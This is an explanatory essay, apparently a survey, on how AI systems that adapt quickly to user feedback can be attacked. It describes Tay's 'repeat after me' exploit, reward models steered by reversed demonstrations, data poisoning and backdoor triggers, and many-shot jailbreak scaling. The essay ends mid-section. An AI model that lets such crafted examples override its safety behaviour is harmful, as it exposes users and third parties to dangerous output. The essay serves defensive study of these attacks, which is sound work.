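# Fast Adaptation to User Feedback as an Attack Surface

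## What fast adaptation is and who might exploit it

Some AI systems change their behaviour after very little feedback, such as a few examples in a prompt, a few ratings or one evening of clicks. This makes them easy to personalise, but it also gives anyone with an ordinary user account some influence over them, which they can abuse.

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated the speech of a young American woman, and its website said "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch. Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability,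 but did not say what the vulnerability was.

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) pieced together a timeline from tweets and forum posts. Users of the message board 4chan opened a thread about Tay at 11:00 on launch day and spent hours baiting it more or less at random, to little effect. At about 16:50, a Twitter user found that Tay would echo any text after the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, instructions appeared on 4chan.

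It is still unclear how much Tay learned from all this and how much it merely repeated. The blogger, who had no access to Tay's code, at first assumed that the echoed text entered Tay's language system and came out again in later conversations, but withdrew the claim the same day after searching for an example and finding none. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, disagrees, saying in its entry on Tay that the bot absorbed the language and repeated it unprompted to innocent users. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* also called it unclear how much Tay had learned. WBOI (2016), a public radio station, reported that Microsoft declined to tell NPR how it had written the algorithm.

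The answer matters because the two failures need different fixes. If Tay only repeated what users told it to say, every offensive tweet needed its own instigator, and removing one command would have stopped most of them. If Tay learned, a small group changed what everyone else received. Exploring Possibility Space includes an example that fits the second description better than Tay does. A hobbyist reported that a home-made chatbot turned racist a day or two after activation, and the logs pointed to one vitriolic user. The chatbot still lapsed occasionally months later. This is an anecdote from a comment thread, but it describes the failure Tay is famous for.

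### Why builders want systems that adapt quickly

A *steerable system* is one whose reward or behaviour shifts after a few user-supplied examples, ratings or actions. In a closely related formal definition from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), a model M is steerable with respect to a set of attributes A if, for an input x and any attribute a in A, the response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a. The attribute might be a value, a framework or a population, and it is given to the model explicitly. A system that adapts to feedback has to infer the attribute from what the user does, so a user can imply any attribute by faking the behaviour that goes with it.

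There are good reasons to build such systems. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* points out that a model tuned strongly towards one set of values is of little use to people who do not share them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, add that a single preference model fitted to people who disagree averages over their preferences and so favours the majority. Personalisation is the obvious remedy. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, explain that it has to be fast because no individual supplies much feedback and most users arrive after training has ended. The system must therefore infer a new user's preferences from a handful of comparisons. The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts the need for only minimal context as an advantage of personalised methods.

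The *adaptation rate* is how much a system's behaviour changes per example or rating. Builders of personalised systems try to raise it, but every increase also lets a hostile user change the system's behaviour more with each rating.

### How feedback becomes behaviour

Most of these systems rest on a *reward model*, a model that scores responses and stands in for human preferences. It learns from comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores r(A) and r(B) into a probability:

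P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. The slope of that expression determines how hard one choice pushes on the score gap. If the model already gives A a 95% chance of winning, one more vote for A pushes the gap with a force of 0.05, while one vote for B pushes the other way with a force of 0.95, 19 times as much. Among honest raters who favour A 95% of the time, these pushes cancel because votes for B are 19 times rarer. Someone who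 deliberately votes for B can upset that balance with few votes.

Ordinary training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *In-context learning* does not change them. Instead, the user or the operator places examples, called *shots*, in the prompt, and the model picks up the pattern and applies it to the next case. The effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. To steer a reward model this way, the operator supplies *preference demonstrations*, which are prompts with two responses each, one marked as preferred. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model for this use in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*.

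Models do not always learn the user's preferences from such examples. When Wang and colleagues swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on the examples to describe a user with the opposite tastes, 85.95% of the reward models' predictions stayed the same. The models did use the examples, since adding them raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%, but they seem to have relied on other cues, such as the topics of the user's earlier questions. An attacker who only flipped labels would therefore have achieved little against these models, though Wang and colleagues treat the insensitivity as a defect and propose a method to remove it.

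Ratings can also change the weights themselves. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, describe three common methods:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) typically fits a reward model to people's comparisons, then trains the language model to write responses that score well. A rating acts at one remove, by changing the scorer.
- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs, using log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), up to a constant multiplier, in place of r in the Bradley-Terry formula. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability under the *reference model*, a fixed earlier version.
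- *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) needs no pairs, only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response, and it makes that response more or less probable relative to the reference model. This is the kind of feedback that the rating buttons in a chat product collect.

All three usually limit how far the model may drift from the reference model, and the drift is usually measured by the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a given prompt, this is the sum, over all possible responses y, of π(y) × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two models agree. If the reference model chose between two answers at even odds and the new one splits them 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Training penalizes this divergence, so a large departure must bring enough improvement to outweigh the penalty. But the penalty is normally averaged over many prompts. If the same shift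 occurred on only one prompt in ten thousand, the average would be about 0.00004. A KL penalty is therefore much better at detecting a general change in the model's behavior than a change on one narrow subject, which may be all an attacker wants.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Security researchers describe an attacker by goals, capabilities and knowledge, as NIST (2025), the US standards agency, does in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The *feedback attacker* wants to push a system towards a chosen behaviour and can only write prompts, rate responses, click on things and open accounts, as any ordinary user can. A fake account run by someone who controls several is a *sockpuppet*, and an attack that uses many sockpuppets is a *Sybil attack*.

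The feedback attacker cannot edit the training data or the weights. As Hillel and colleagues specify, the attacker chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model always writes the response. Much earlier work on poisoned preference data assumed an attacker who could write the responses too. Providers have had some reason to think the weaker attacker harmless, since one person's ratings are far outnumbered by everyone else's and preference tuning is commonly thought to change tone more than substance. Hillel and colleagues dispute both points with experiments on ratings, described in a later section.

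Judging by Tay, an attacker needs hardly any knowledge of how the system works. The 4chan users had none, and someone still found the useful command by chance within six hours of the first thread.

How much harm this attacker can do depends on the *scope* of the shift, meaning who is affected by it.

| Scope | Typical channel | How long the shift lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Examples in the prompt | Until the examples leave the prompt |
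| One account | Stored memory, a personal reward model, a recommendation profile | Until someone corrects or deletes it |
| All users | Ratings that feed retraining, behaviour data in a shared recommender | Until the operator retrains or rolls back |

When adaptation affects only one conversation, the attacker is usually also the person who receives the changed responses. The change can still be harmful, because a user may want help with something the provider forbids. When adaptation affects one account, the main worry is hostile material that reaches someone else's account, for instance inside a document that their assistant reads. When adaptation affects all users, the attacker reaches strangers directly.

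A high adaptation rate is easiest to justify when the scope is narrow. A personal reward model that changes sharply after five comparisons is working as intended, but if a shared model did the same, the most recent raters could control it. Personal and shared scopes are less separate than the table suggests. In Cai and colleagues' design, each user has private weights, but these combine scoring functions that all users share and that are trained on many users' comparisons. If an operator later retrained the shared functions on customers' feedback, that feedback would move from the table's second row to its third.

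### Hostile users and unusual ones

*Poisoned feedback* is ratings or examples that someone gives to change a system's later behaviour rather than to report an honest preference. The definition depends on motive, which the data does not record. For example, a programming teacher might ask for deliberately flawed code to show a class and give the result a thumbs-up. An attacker who wants the model to write insecure code for other people could submit the same prompt and rating.

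Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model the problem mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each rater's values are described by a list of numbers, θ. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the true θ, while a strategic rater's follow it with a false θ, picked to pull the trained system towards what the rater really wants. An honest person could hold the values described by any plausible false θ, so a system that has only the choices cannot tell whether the rater is honest.

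Strategic raters need not be malicious. Someone who exaggerates a sincere opinion to give it more weight is also misreporting. Still, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for one existing method, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater disagrees with everyone else and overstates a preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about.

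A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can ever gain by lying. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for k raters delivers, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the achievable average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses a classic theorem that any voting rule nobody can game must either obey one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Real raters may be far more benign than the worst case, but the result rules out a general fix.

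Research on *federated learning* also reaches a similar conclusion. In federated learning, many participants ("workers") each compute updates from their own data, and a central server combines them. A worker is called Byzantine if it may send anything. One defence is to replace the plain average with a rule that discounts outliers, such as a median. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes an attack that beat several of these rules by having every malicious worker copy the same honest worker. No filter can catch the copies, since each is a legitimate contribution. When 5 of 25 workers were malicious and the honest workers' data differed, accuracy was 64% under the median rule and 93% under plain averaging.

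The median rule also failed with no attackers present. On an image dataset with some classes much rarer than others, it reached 80% accuracy, compared with 99% for averaging, because it treated the honest minority as outliers and in effect learned only the most common classes. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) describes the same confusion between a malicious update and a correct one from a worker with unusual data.

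A feedback attacker is less powerful than a Byzantine worker because it cannot send arbitrary updates, so the accuracy figures do not apply to chatbots, though the underlying difficulty probably does. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) studies the weaker attacker, who can corrupt only data. It proves that when participants differ from one another, those whose data is wholly corrupt do more harm than those whose data is partly corrupt. Personalised systems are built on the assumption that their users differ from one another.

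Screening raters by their pattern of answers has the same problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from preference data and found that the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many such ratings express no real opinion, in which case dropping them is an improvement. But some of those raters may have held real but unsettled views, which the filter would have discarded, and the ratings alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

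Cai and colleagues give extra weight in training to users whose preferences are hard for the model to predict, so that unusual people are not neglected. That aim seems fair, but a hostile user in the training data would also be hard to predict, so the same rule would amplify the attack.

An operator who cannot tell users' motives from their feedback can look at other evidence, such as whether fifty accounts were opened on the same afternoon. The operator can also limit which behaviors feedback can teach the model, regardless of who gives it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* accepts that someone must decide which attributes are acceptable in a steerable model. Such a limit would have blocked most of what Tay posted, but it does much less against an attacker who steers the model toward something that looks respectable, such as a false but sober-sounding claim about a company's earnings.

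## How a few examples change a reward model

Hong and colleagues built a reward model that takes its standards from the preference demonstrations in its prompt. They also tried demonstrations that favour harmful answers, which directly measures how much examples alone can change a reward model.

### From demonstrations to a score

The prompt begins with N demonstrations, followed by a new question and one candidate response. It has no written instructions, so the model has to infer from the examples what separates chosen responses from rejected ones, which might be politeness, correct mathematics or the refusal of dangerous requests.

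For every candidate, the model outputs two numbers. The utility, u, does the job of an ordinary reward score. The confidence, s, reflects how much evidence the examples offer. To compare responses A and B, the method combines the four numbers:

μ = σ(u(A) − u(B))

τ = softplus(s(A)) + softplus(s(B)) + 1, where softplus(x) = log(1 + e^x).

Here μ is the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B, and τ measures how certain that estimate is. Together they define a Beta distribution, Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ), over the possible values of the true probability. Its two parameters work like vote counts, so Beta(3, 1) corresponds to three votes for A and one for B. Its mean is 0.75, but the true value could easily be 0.5 or 0.95. Beta(300, 100) has the same mean but puts nearly all its weight between 0.71 and 0.79.

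The training loss has two parts. The first penalises the model for giving a low probability to the response that the annotator chose. The second penalises confidence, using the KL divergence between the model's Beta distribution and a fixed prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability as equally likely. The weight on the second part, λ(N) = λ/N, shrinks as the number of examples, N, grows, so the model can be more confident when it has seen more examples.

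Hong and colleagues prove that the loss on a single pair has exactly one lowest point, at

μ* = (α0 + 1/λ(N)) / (α0 + β0 + 1/λ(N)),

where α0 and β0 are the two parameters of the prior, both equal to 1 here. In most of their experiments λ was 0.1, so 1/λ(N) equals 10N. With one example, μ* is 11/12, or 0.917. With eight it is 81/82, or 0.988. In terms of the tally, the prior contributes two votes and each example adds ten. If λ were 1, each example would add only one vote, and the two figures would be 0.667 and 0.9.

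The theorem describes the output that the training loss aims for on pairs where the examples and the correct answer come from the same data. It guarantees no protection against an attacker. After training, the weights are fixed and the penalty no longer applies. The theorem keeps μ* below 1, which guards against overconfidence, but a model can satisfy it and still assign 98.8% probability to a harmful answer.

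### What the demonstrations did

Hong and colleagues first checked that examples help. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models in chat, safety, code and mathematics, their steerable model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. A conventional reward model trained on the same preference data scored 70.2% with no examples, so the steerable model needed 64 to match it.

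With only one example, safety accuracy depended heavily on which example was used. Its standard deviation across four runs was 15.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 with two examples. Four runs are too few for a precise estimate, but whoever picks a single example evidently has a lot of influence.

The team then reversed the labels in two datasets on safety, helpfulness and honesty, marking the worse response in each demonstration as the preferred one, and scored the model on new pairs by the same reversed standard. The model's agreement with the reversed labels rose with the number of examples, reaching up to 89%, even where the demonstrations favoured harmful or dishonest answers. The conventional reward models in the comparison did not adapt, because their standards were fixed in training. In a separate test on RM-Bench with 64 ordinary demonstrations, two of them got slightly worse,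 falling from 70.2% to 67.8% and from 68.2% to 64.9%.

The 89% comes from a test in which the experimenters wrote every label, but a feedback attacker will often control only some of the examples. Hong and colleagues tested that case by flipping from 0% to 100% of the labels on demonstrations about safety, in steps of ten percentage points, and then testing the model on moral dilemmas. If 30% of the labels were flipped, a perfectly calibrated model would follow the flipped preference on 30% of the dilemmas. The model's rate differed from the share of flipped labels by an average of 9.9 percentage points with eight examples and 7.6 with 64.

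Influence was therefore roughly proportional. A hostile minority did not take control of the model, but there was no sign of a threshold below which its examples had no effect. That seems fair for a question of taste, but it is more worrying for a question about explosives, where an operator would want the wrong answer to almost never win.

Some of the steering needed no false labels. Hong and colleagues mixed demonstrations from two parts of RM-Bench, one with harmless requests that a model should answer and one with dangerous requests that it should refuse. As the share of harmless requests rose, the reward model got better at favouring answers and worse at favouring refusals. An attacker who can choose the demonstrations in the prompt could exploit this, and an operator who checked each label would find no errors.

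The effects can also outlast the prompt. In a further experiment, the reward model's prompt contained eight demonstrations of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning, and its rewards were used to train a smaller language model. The smaller model's accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 37.2% to 53.8%, compared with 50.4% when an automatic answer checker supplied the rewards. The eight examples were benign, but they influenced the smaller model's weights, and deleting them from the prompt afterwards would not undo that. Nobody has reported the same experiment with reversed demonstrations.

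Hong and colleagues warn that their model "could be steered to prefer harmful behaviors". They recommend restricting access to unsafe demonstrations, monitoring for misuse, and keeping safety filters on regardless of the preference the model infers. They did not test any of these measures. Their models had only three or four billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger ones.

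### Whether a model follows the labels depends on its training

The 89% seems to contradict the finding by Wang and colleagues that in-context reward models mostly ignore reversed labels. A comparison by Hong and colleagues partly reconciles the two. They trained a plain version of their model, with demonstrations in the prompt but without the Beta distribution or the KL penalty. With 32 examples from a safety dataset, it missed the calibration target by 26 percentage points on average, against 10 for the full method. A model that ignored the labels and guessed at random would miss by 27, so the plain version did about as well as guessing, much like the models that Wang and colleagues tested. Adding the Beta distribution without the penalty only reduced the miss to 25 points. The penalty, which was meant to prevent overconfidence, thus also made the model much more responsive to labels, including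 hostile ones.

Wang and colleagues achieve the same responsiveness with a different method, which gives each user a private copy of a small part of the reward model's weights. For each comparison, the method adjusts these weights using the difference between the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, so that future responses score higher if they resemble the chosen one and lower if they resemble the rejected one. The adjustments add up, and reversing every label changes the sign of each one. For a simplified model with one layer block, Wang and colleagues prove that this reversal produces an exactly equal and opposite change in the score gap.

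In Wang and colleagues' experiments, reversing the labels overturned 77.8% of the method's previously correct predictions, compared with 14% for ordinary in-context models. The method also predicted users' preferences more accurately, scoring 75.4% on one dataset where the in-context approach scored 53.3%. Wang and colleagues do not discuss attackers, but their proof implies that an attacker could gain influence by repeating a comparison. The nudges add up and the update rule has no cap, so ten copies of the same comparison push the simplified model ten times as far as one.

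*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the language model that writes the responses. During training, the model sees a few labelled comparisons from one user and predicts that user's choice on a comparison it has not seen. By repeating this across many users, it learns to infer tastes from little evidence. Real data of this kind is scarce, so the team generated more than a million preferences from invented users.

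Another language model judged FSPO's responses better than those of an unpersonalised model 87% of the time on average for invented users. In a study with 50 real participants and 11 questions, FSPO won 68% of comparisons against the base model and 72% against a fine-tuned one. In a task on writing reviews, some users preferred positive reviews and others negative ones, so the same model had to favour one or the other depending on the labels. Its win rate was 78% with four labels, and eight raised it only to 80%.

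Singh and colleagues point out that N yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, or 256 with eight labels. An impostor who supplies the labels of a given kind of user therefore gets the same treatment as a real one. One variant of FSPO writes a description of the user before it responds. An operator could read that description and notice if it portrayed someone who wants dangerous advice. However, the paper proposes the description as a way to improve responses and does not test it as a safeguard. Singh and colleagues excluded contested values from their experiments and studied milder tastes, such as travel preferences. They concede that personalisation might amplify harmful views and that they did nothing specific to prevent it.

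A more constrained design is Meta Reward Modeling, the system of shared scoring functions and private weights from Cai and colleagues. The main experiments used only two functions:

r(x, y) = w1 × φ1(x, y) + w2 × φ2(x, y).

A new user starts with default weights, and the system adjusts them in a single training step on that user's comparisons. Someone who controls the comparisons can change the balance between the functions φ1 and φ2 but can't introduce a standard that neither measures. The single step also limits how far the weights move, since each comparison can change a weight by at most a fixed step size times the difference between the two responses' scores on that function. The formula still allows a weight to turn negative, which would reward responses for scoring lower on that function.

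These limits reduce accuracy. Meta Reward Modeling predicted preferences in conversations with 65.3% accuracy, only about one percentage point better than a model with no personalisation. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it scored 69.6% on the dataset where their method reached 75.4%. They suggest that a small set of shared functions may be too simple to capture complicated tastes.

Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that their system does not enforce safety constraints. For future work, they propose adding constraints or regularisation that apply to all users during training, or running a shared safety model alongside the personal rewards to filter unsafe outputs. They worry that a reward learned from a few narrow comparisons is easy to game, and suggest that future work use more varied feedback and check the results externally.

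The builders of these personalised systems measured how well they serve honest users and left hostile users to later research. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns, but only in general terms, that malicious actors could use personalisation to get around safety limits. The PreferenceHack benchmark, from *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), comes closer to a test. It gives a reward model 80 examples, then uses 920 others to check whether known biases skew its scores. It does not test what happens when someone tampers with the 80 examples.

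### Tampering with the examples in image recognition

Researchers have tested that kind of tampering on image recognition systems that use *meta-learning*. These systems train on many small tasks so that they can learn a new one from a few examples, called its *support set*. FSPO and Meta Reward Modeling also use meta-learning, treating each user as a task.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, attacked a well-known method called MAML, on which Cai and colleagues based theirs. The system had to learn five new categories of image from 25 labelled pictures, five for each category. The attacker left the labels alone and changed the pictures too slightly for a person to notice. When the system adapted in one training step, its accuracy on new pictures changed as follows:

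| Pictures altered, out of 25 | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after random noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 62.9% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 62.2% |

With ten altered pictures, the system did worse than guessing, which would give 20% accuracy. Slower adaptation helped somewhat. When the system took ten training steps on the same 25 pictures, one altered picture lowered its accuracy by 10 percentage points instead of 15.

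Xu and colleagues also made the system worse at recognising one category of picture by altering only pictures of another. This hardly worked on prototypical networks, a different kind of meta-learner that classifies a new picture by how close it lies to the examples of each category. How far the damage from a bad example spreads therefore depends on how the system adapts as well as how quickly.

Xu and colleagues' attacker knew every weight in the system and used them to calculate each change. Random noise of the same size did almost nothing, so the calculation was essential. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) examined what happens without full knowledge. Its attack altered pictures in the support set jointly, and changing only 20% of the set was highly effective if the attacker had the exact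 model. When the attacker prepared the pictures on one model and used them against a slightly different one, altering them jointly no longer had an advantage. The effect also shrank markedly when the changes were small and half of the support set was left clean.

Feedback attackers are normally in a weaker position than the attackers in these two studies, because they can't see the weights or alter the responses they rate. But they can give false labels, which neither study allowed. The accuracy figures are therefore of little use for predicting how well such attacks would work on chatbots. Each example probably still matters a great deal, though, when a system has only 25 from which to learn a task.

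### The same number of examples for honest and hostile users

A simple calculation puts numbers on the trade-off between fast personalisation and resistance to attack. Suppose a system starts out 90% confident that a user will prefer the safe response to the unsafe one, and that this belief carries as much weight as n0 earlier observations. In the language of the tally, it starts with 0.9 × n0 votes for the safe response and 0.1 × n0 against. After m examples that all favour the unsafe response, its confidence in the safe one is

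0.9 × n0 / (n0 + m).

This falls below 0.5 once m exceeds 0.8 × n0.

| Weight of the prior (n0) | Contrary examples needed | Confidence after 5 | Confidence after 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 41 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 401 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The formula doesn't depend on motive, so an honest user with contrary tastes needs as many examples as an attacker to change the reward model. Honest users seldom supply that many. In one of the datasets that Cai and colleagues used, participants contributed six conversations each on average. If each conversation counted as one example, six would move a system with n0 = 500 only from 0.90 to 0.89. A system with n0 = 5 would adapt at once to either an average participant or an attacker.

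Using different values of n0 for different subjects could soften the dilemma. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) proposes a division that would suit this. It would let users decide tone, length and format, and add safeguards on value-laden topics, but factual accuracy and harm to third parties must not depend on anyone's preferences. n0 would then be small for tone and effectively infinite for instructions on making a weapon. The respond-or-refuse experiment suggests that keeping subjects separate is hard, since correct examples about harmless requests were enough to change how the model judged dangerous ones.

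In a system that everyone shares, other users' examples would also count. If h of them favour the safe response, an attacker needs more than 0.8 × n0 + h contrary examples, so each honest example would cancel a hostile one. The hope that a large user base protects a system rests on this reasoning, which assumes that training counts every example equally. Experiments on changing a model's weights show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

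Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, took two leading reward models trained on 26 million comparisons and trained them further on just 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, with the harmful advice marked as preferred. Before this, one of the models had never scored harmful advice above sound advice on their test set, which covered eight subjects, including law and home repairs. Afterwards it did so in 88% of cases when trained on the medical pairs and 98% when trained on the financial pairs. Its overall score on a standard benchmark fell by only about five points, so an operator who relied on that benchmark might have missed the change. A fixed reward model is safe from examples in a prompt, but anyone who can influence its next round of training could change it this way.

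Clean data may offer little protection even in large amounts. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. When the researchers raised the number of clean training examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. A plausible explanation is that ordinary examples do not contain the trigger, so they do not teach the model how to respond to it. An attacker who targets a narrow subject might benefit in the same way, since few honest users will have rated anything on it.

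In some cases clean data even helps the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes attempts to make models answer the prompt "Michael" in German while leaving other prompts unaffected. One model, Qwen3-8B, did this at most 4% of the time when trained on 100,000 poisoned examples alone. When the poisoned examples were mixed with 100,000 clean ones, 500 were enough to teach it the behaviour, though 400 were not. Very large amounts of clean data weakened the effect of 500 poisoned examples. But with 1,500, the behaviour reached a peak rate of at least 42% at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples.

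These experiments changed a model's weights. The tally may better describe the effect of examples in a prompt, since Hong and colleagues measured a roughly proportional response. In either case, an operator can't work out n0 from the size of the training set. The only reliable way to find it is to give the system contrary examples on the subjects that matter and count how many it takes to change the answer.

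## Jailbreaks built from examples in the prompt

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. One family relies entirely on examples. The prompt opens with an invented conversation in which an assistant complies with one bad request after another, and ends with the request the attacker wants answered. With enough examples, the model is likely to comply too.

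These jailbreaks use ordinary in-context learning for a harmful purpose. A language model predicts how a text continues, and safety training has made a refusal the most probable continuation of a dangerous request. Each example of compliance is evidence that the assistant complies in this particular text, so it moves some probability from the refusal to the answer. The examples only establish a pattern and contain no argument that the request is acceptable.

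By contrast, a rater can only judge what the model has already written, and the rating has no effect until the operator trains on it. Someone who writes examples also writes the assistant's half of the conversation, so the examples can show behaviour that the model would almost never produce unprompted. Their effect is immediate and normally ends with the conversation, unless hostile text gets into the assistant's stored memory, which the next section covers. The reversed preference demonstrations described earlier marked a bad response as better than a good one, whereas these examples present the bad response as normal, without comparing it to another.

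### From a few examples to hundreds

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and Wang (2023) studied the short version, which they called the in-context attack. They tested it on GPT-4 with AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful instructions. It succeeded 1% of the time with five examples, 46% with ten and 81% with 20. They also tested a defence that puts examples of refusals in the prompt. Two refusals cut the success rate of a ten-example attack on Vicuna, a small open model, from 87% to 56%.

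During 2023, the maximum length of a prompt grew from about 4,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) to as many as ten million. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used the extra room to scale the attack up to hundreds of examples. On Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, the attack failed completely with five examples and worked consistently with 256.

They measured this on three kinds of test: requests for harmful help, such as with disinformation or weapons; yes-or-no questions that reveal traits such as psychopathy; and harmless questions, to see whether the model would answer with insults. On the harmful requests, the success rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral.

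The examples did not need to match the subject of the final request. When that request was about deception, examples only about discrimination had no effect, but a broad mix from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. A filter that looks for examples on the same subject as the request would therefore miss some attacks.

Anil and colleagues sent their prompts through the developers' APIs because chat products such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented conversation history. Any paying customer can use these APIs.

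### The power law

Success rates are a blunt measure when an attack rarely works, because zero successes in 100 attempts could mean a probability of 1% or of one in a billion. Anil and colleagues therefore measured the probability that the model assigned to particular harmful answers, and found that it followed a simple formula:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C × n^(−α) + K.

The left side is the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer. It is 0 if the answer is certain, 0.69 if its probability is one half and 4.6 if its probability is 1%, so lower values mean a more successful attack. C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the value falls as the number of shots n grows, and K is the floor. If K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The *intercept* of that line is log C, and its steepness, or *slope*, is α.

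The intercept and the slope matter to a defender in very different ways. The probabilities below come from invented values of C and α, with K set to zero.

| Shots | C = 10, α = 0.5 | Higher intercept: C = 20, α = 0.5 | Flatter slope: C = 10, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 54% | 17% |
| 65,536 | 96% | 92% | 54% |

Doubling C and halving α work equally well at 16 shots, but halving α works much better against longer attacks. To get back to 54%, the attacker needs 1,024 shots instead of 256 if C is doubled, and 65,536 if α is halved. Raising K would be better still. With K at 3, the typical probability of a harmful answer could never exceed 5%, however many shots the attacker used.

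Anil and colleagues then gave models examples of six harmless tasks, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions, and found power laws there too. They take this as some evidence that the jailbreak and useful in-context learning share a mechanism. If so, it will be hard to remove one without damaging the other. A more capable model may also be easier to jailbreak. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have steeper slopes and so needed fewer examples.

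Learning from examples may not fully explain why these jailbreaks work. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that prompt length mattered more than the number or harmfulness of the examples in tests on Llama and Qwen models.

Anil and colleagues tested whether more safety training would remedy the problem by tracking the intercept and slope as a model was trained. Training on good responses and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept, but neither reduced the slope. Training the model to respond harmlessly to attack prompts of up to ten shots didn't reduce the slope either. In tests with up to 30 shots, the probability of a harmful answer started lower but rose with each example much as before. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), concluded that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

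Delaying the attack can be enough if the attacker runs out of room in the prompt before it works. But Anil and colleagues also found that combining the examples with other known jailbreaks could reduce the number needed, so this protection is fragile. Operators could restore it by shortening the maximum prompt, but their customers want long prompts.

### Examples as evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for the power law based on Bayes' rule. It treats the model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as "the assistant in this text has a psychopathic personality", and each example as evidence for or against it.

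Bayes' rule says that the odds on a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better the hypothesis predicts the evidence than its rival does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives

log-odds = b + γ × N^(1−α) + a × m.

The function σ from the Bradley-Terry formula converts these log-odds into the probability that the model responds in line with the concept. The term b is the log-odds before any examples, and it is strongly negative for behaviour that safety training suppresses. N is the number of shots and γ the strength of the evidence in them. If every example counted fully, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. The exponent 1 − α makes later examples count for less. (This α is not the one in the power law, where a larger value means faster learning. Here it means slower learning.)

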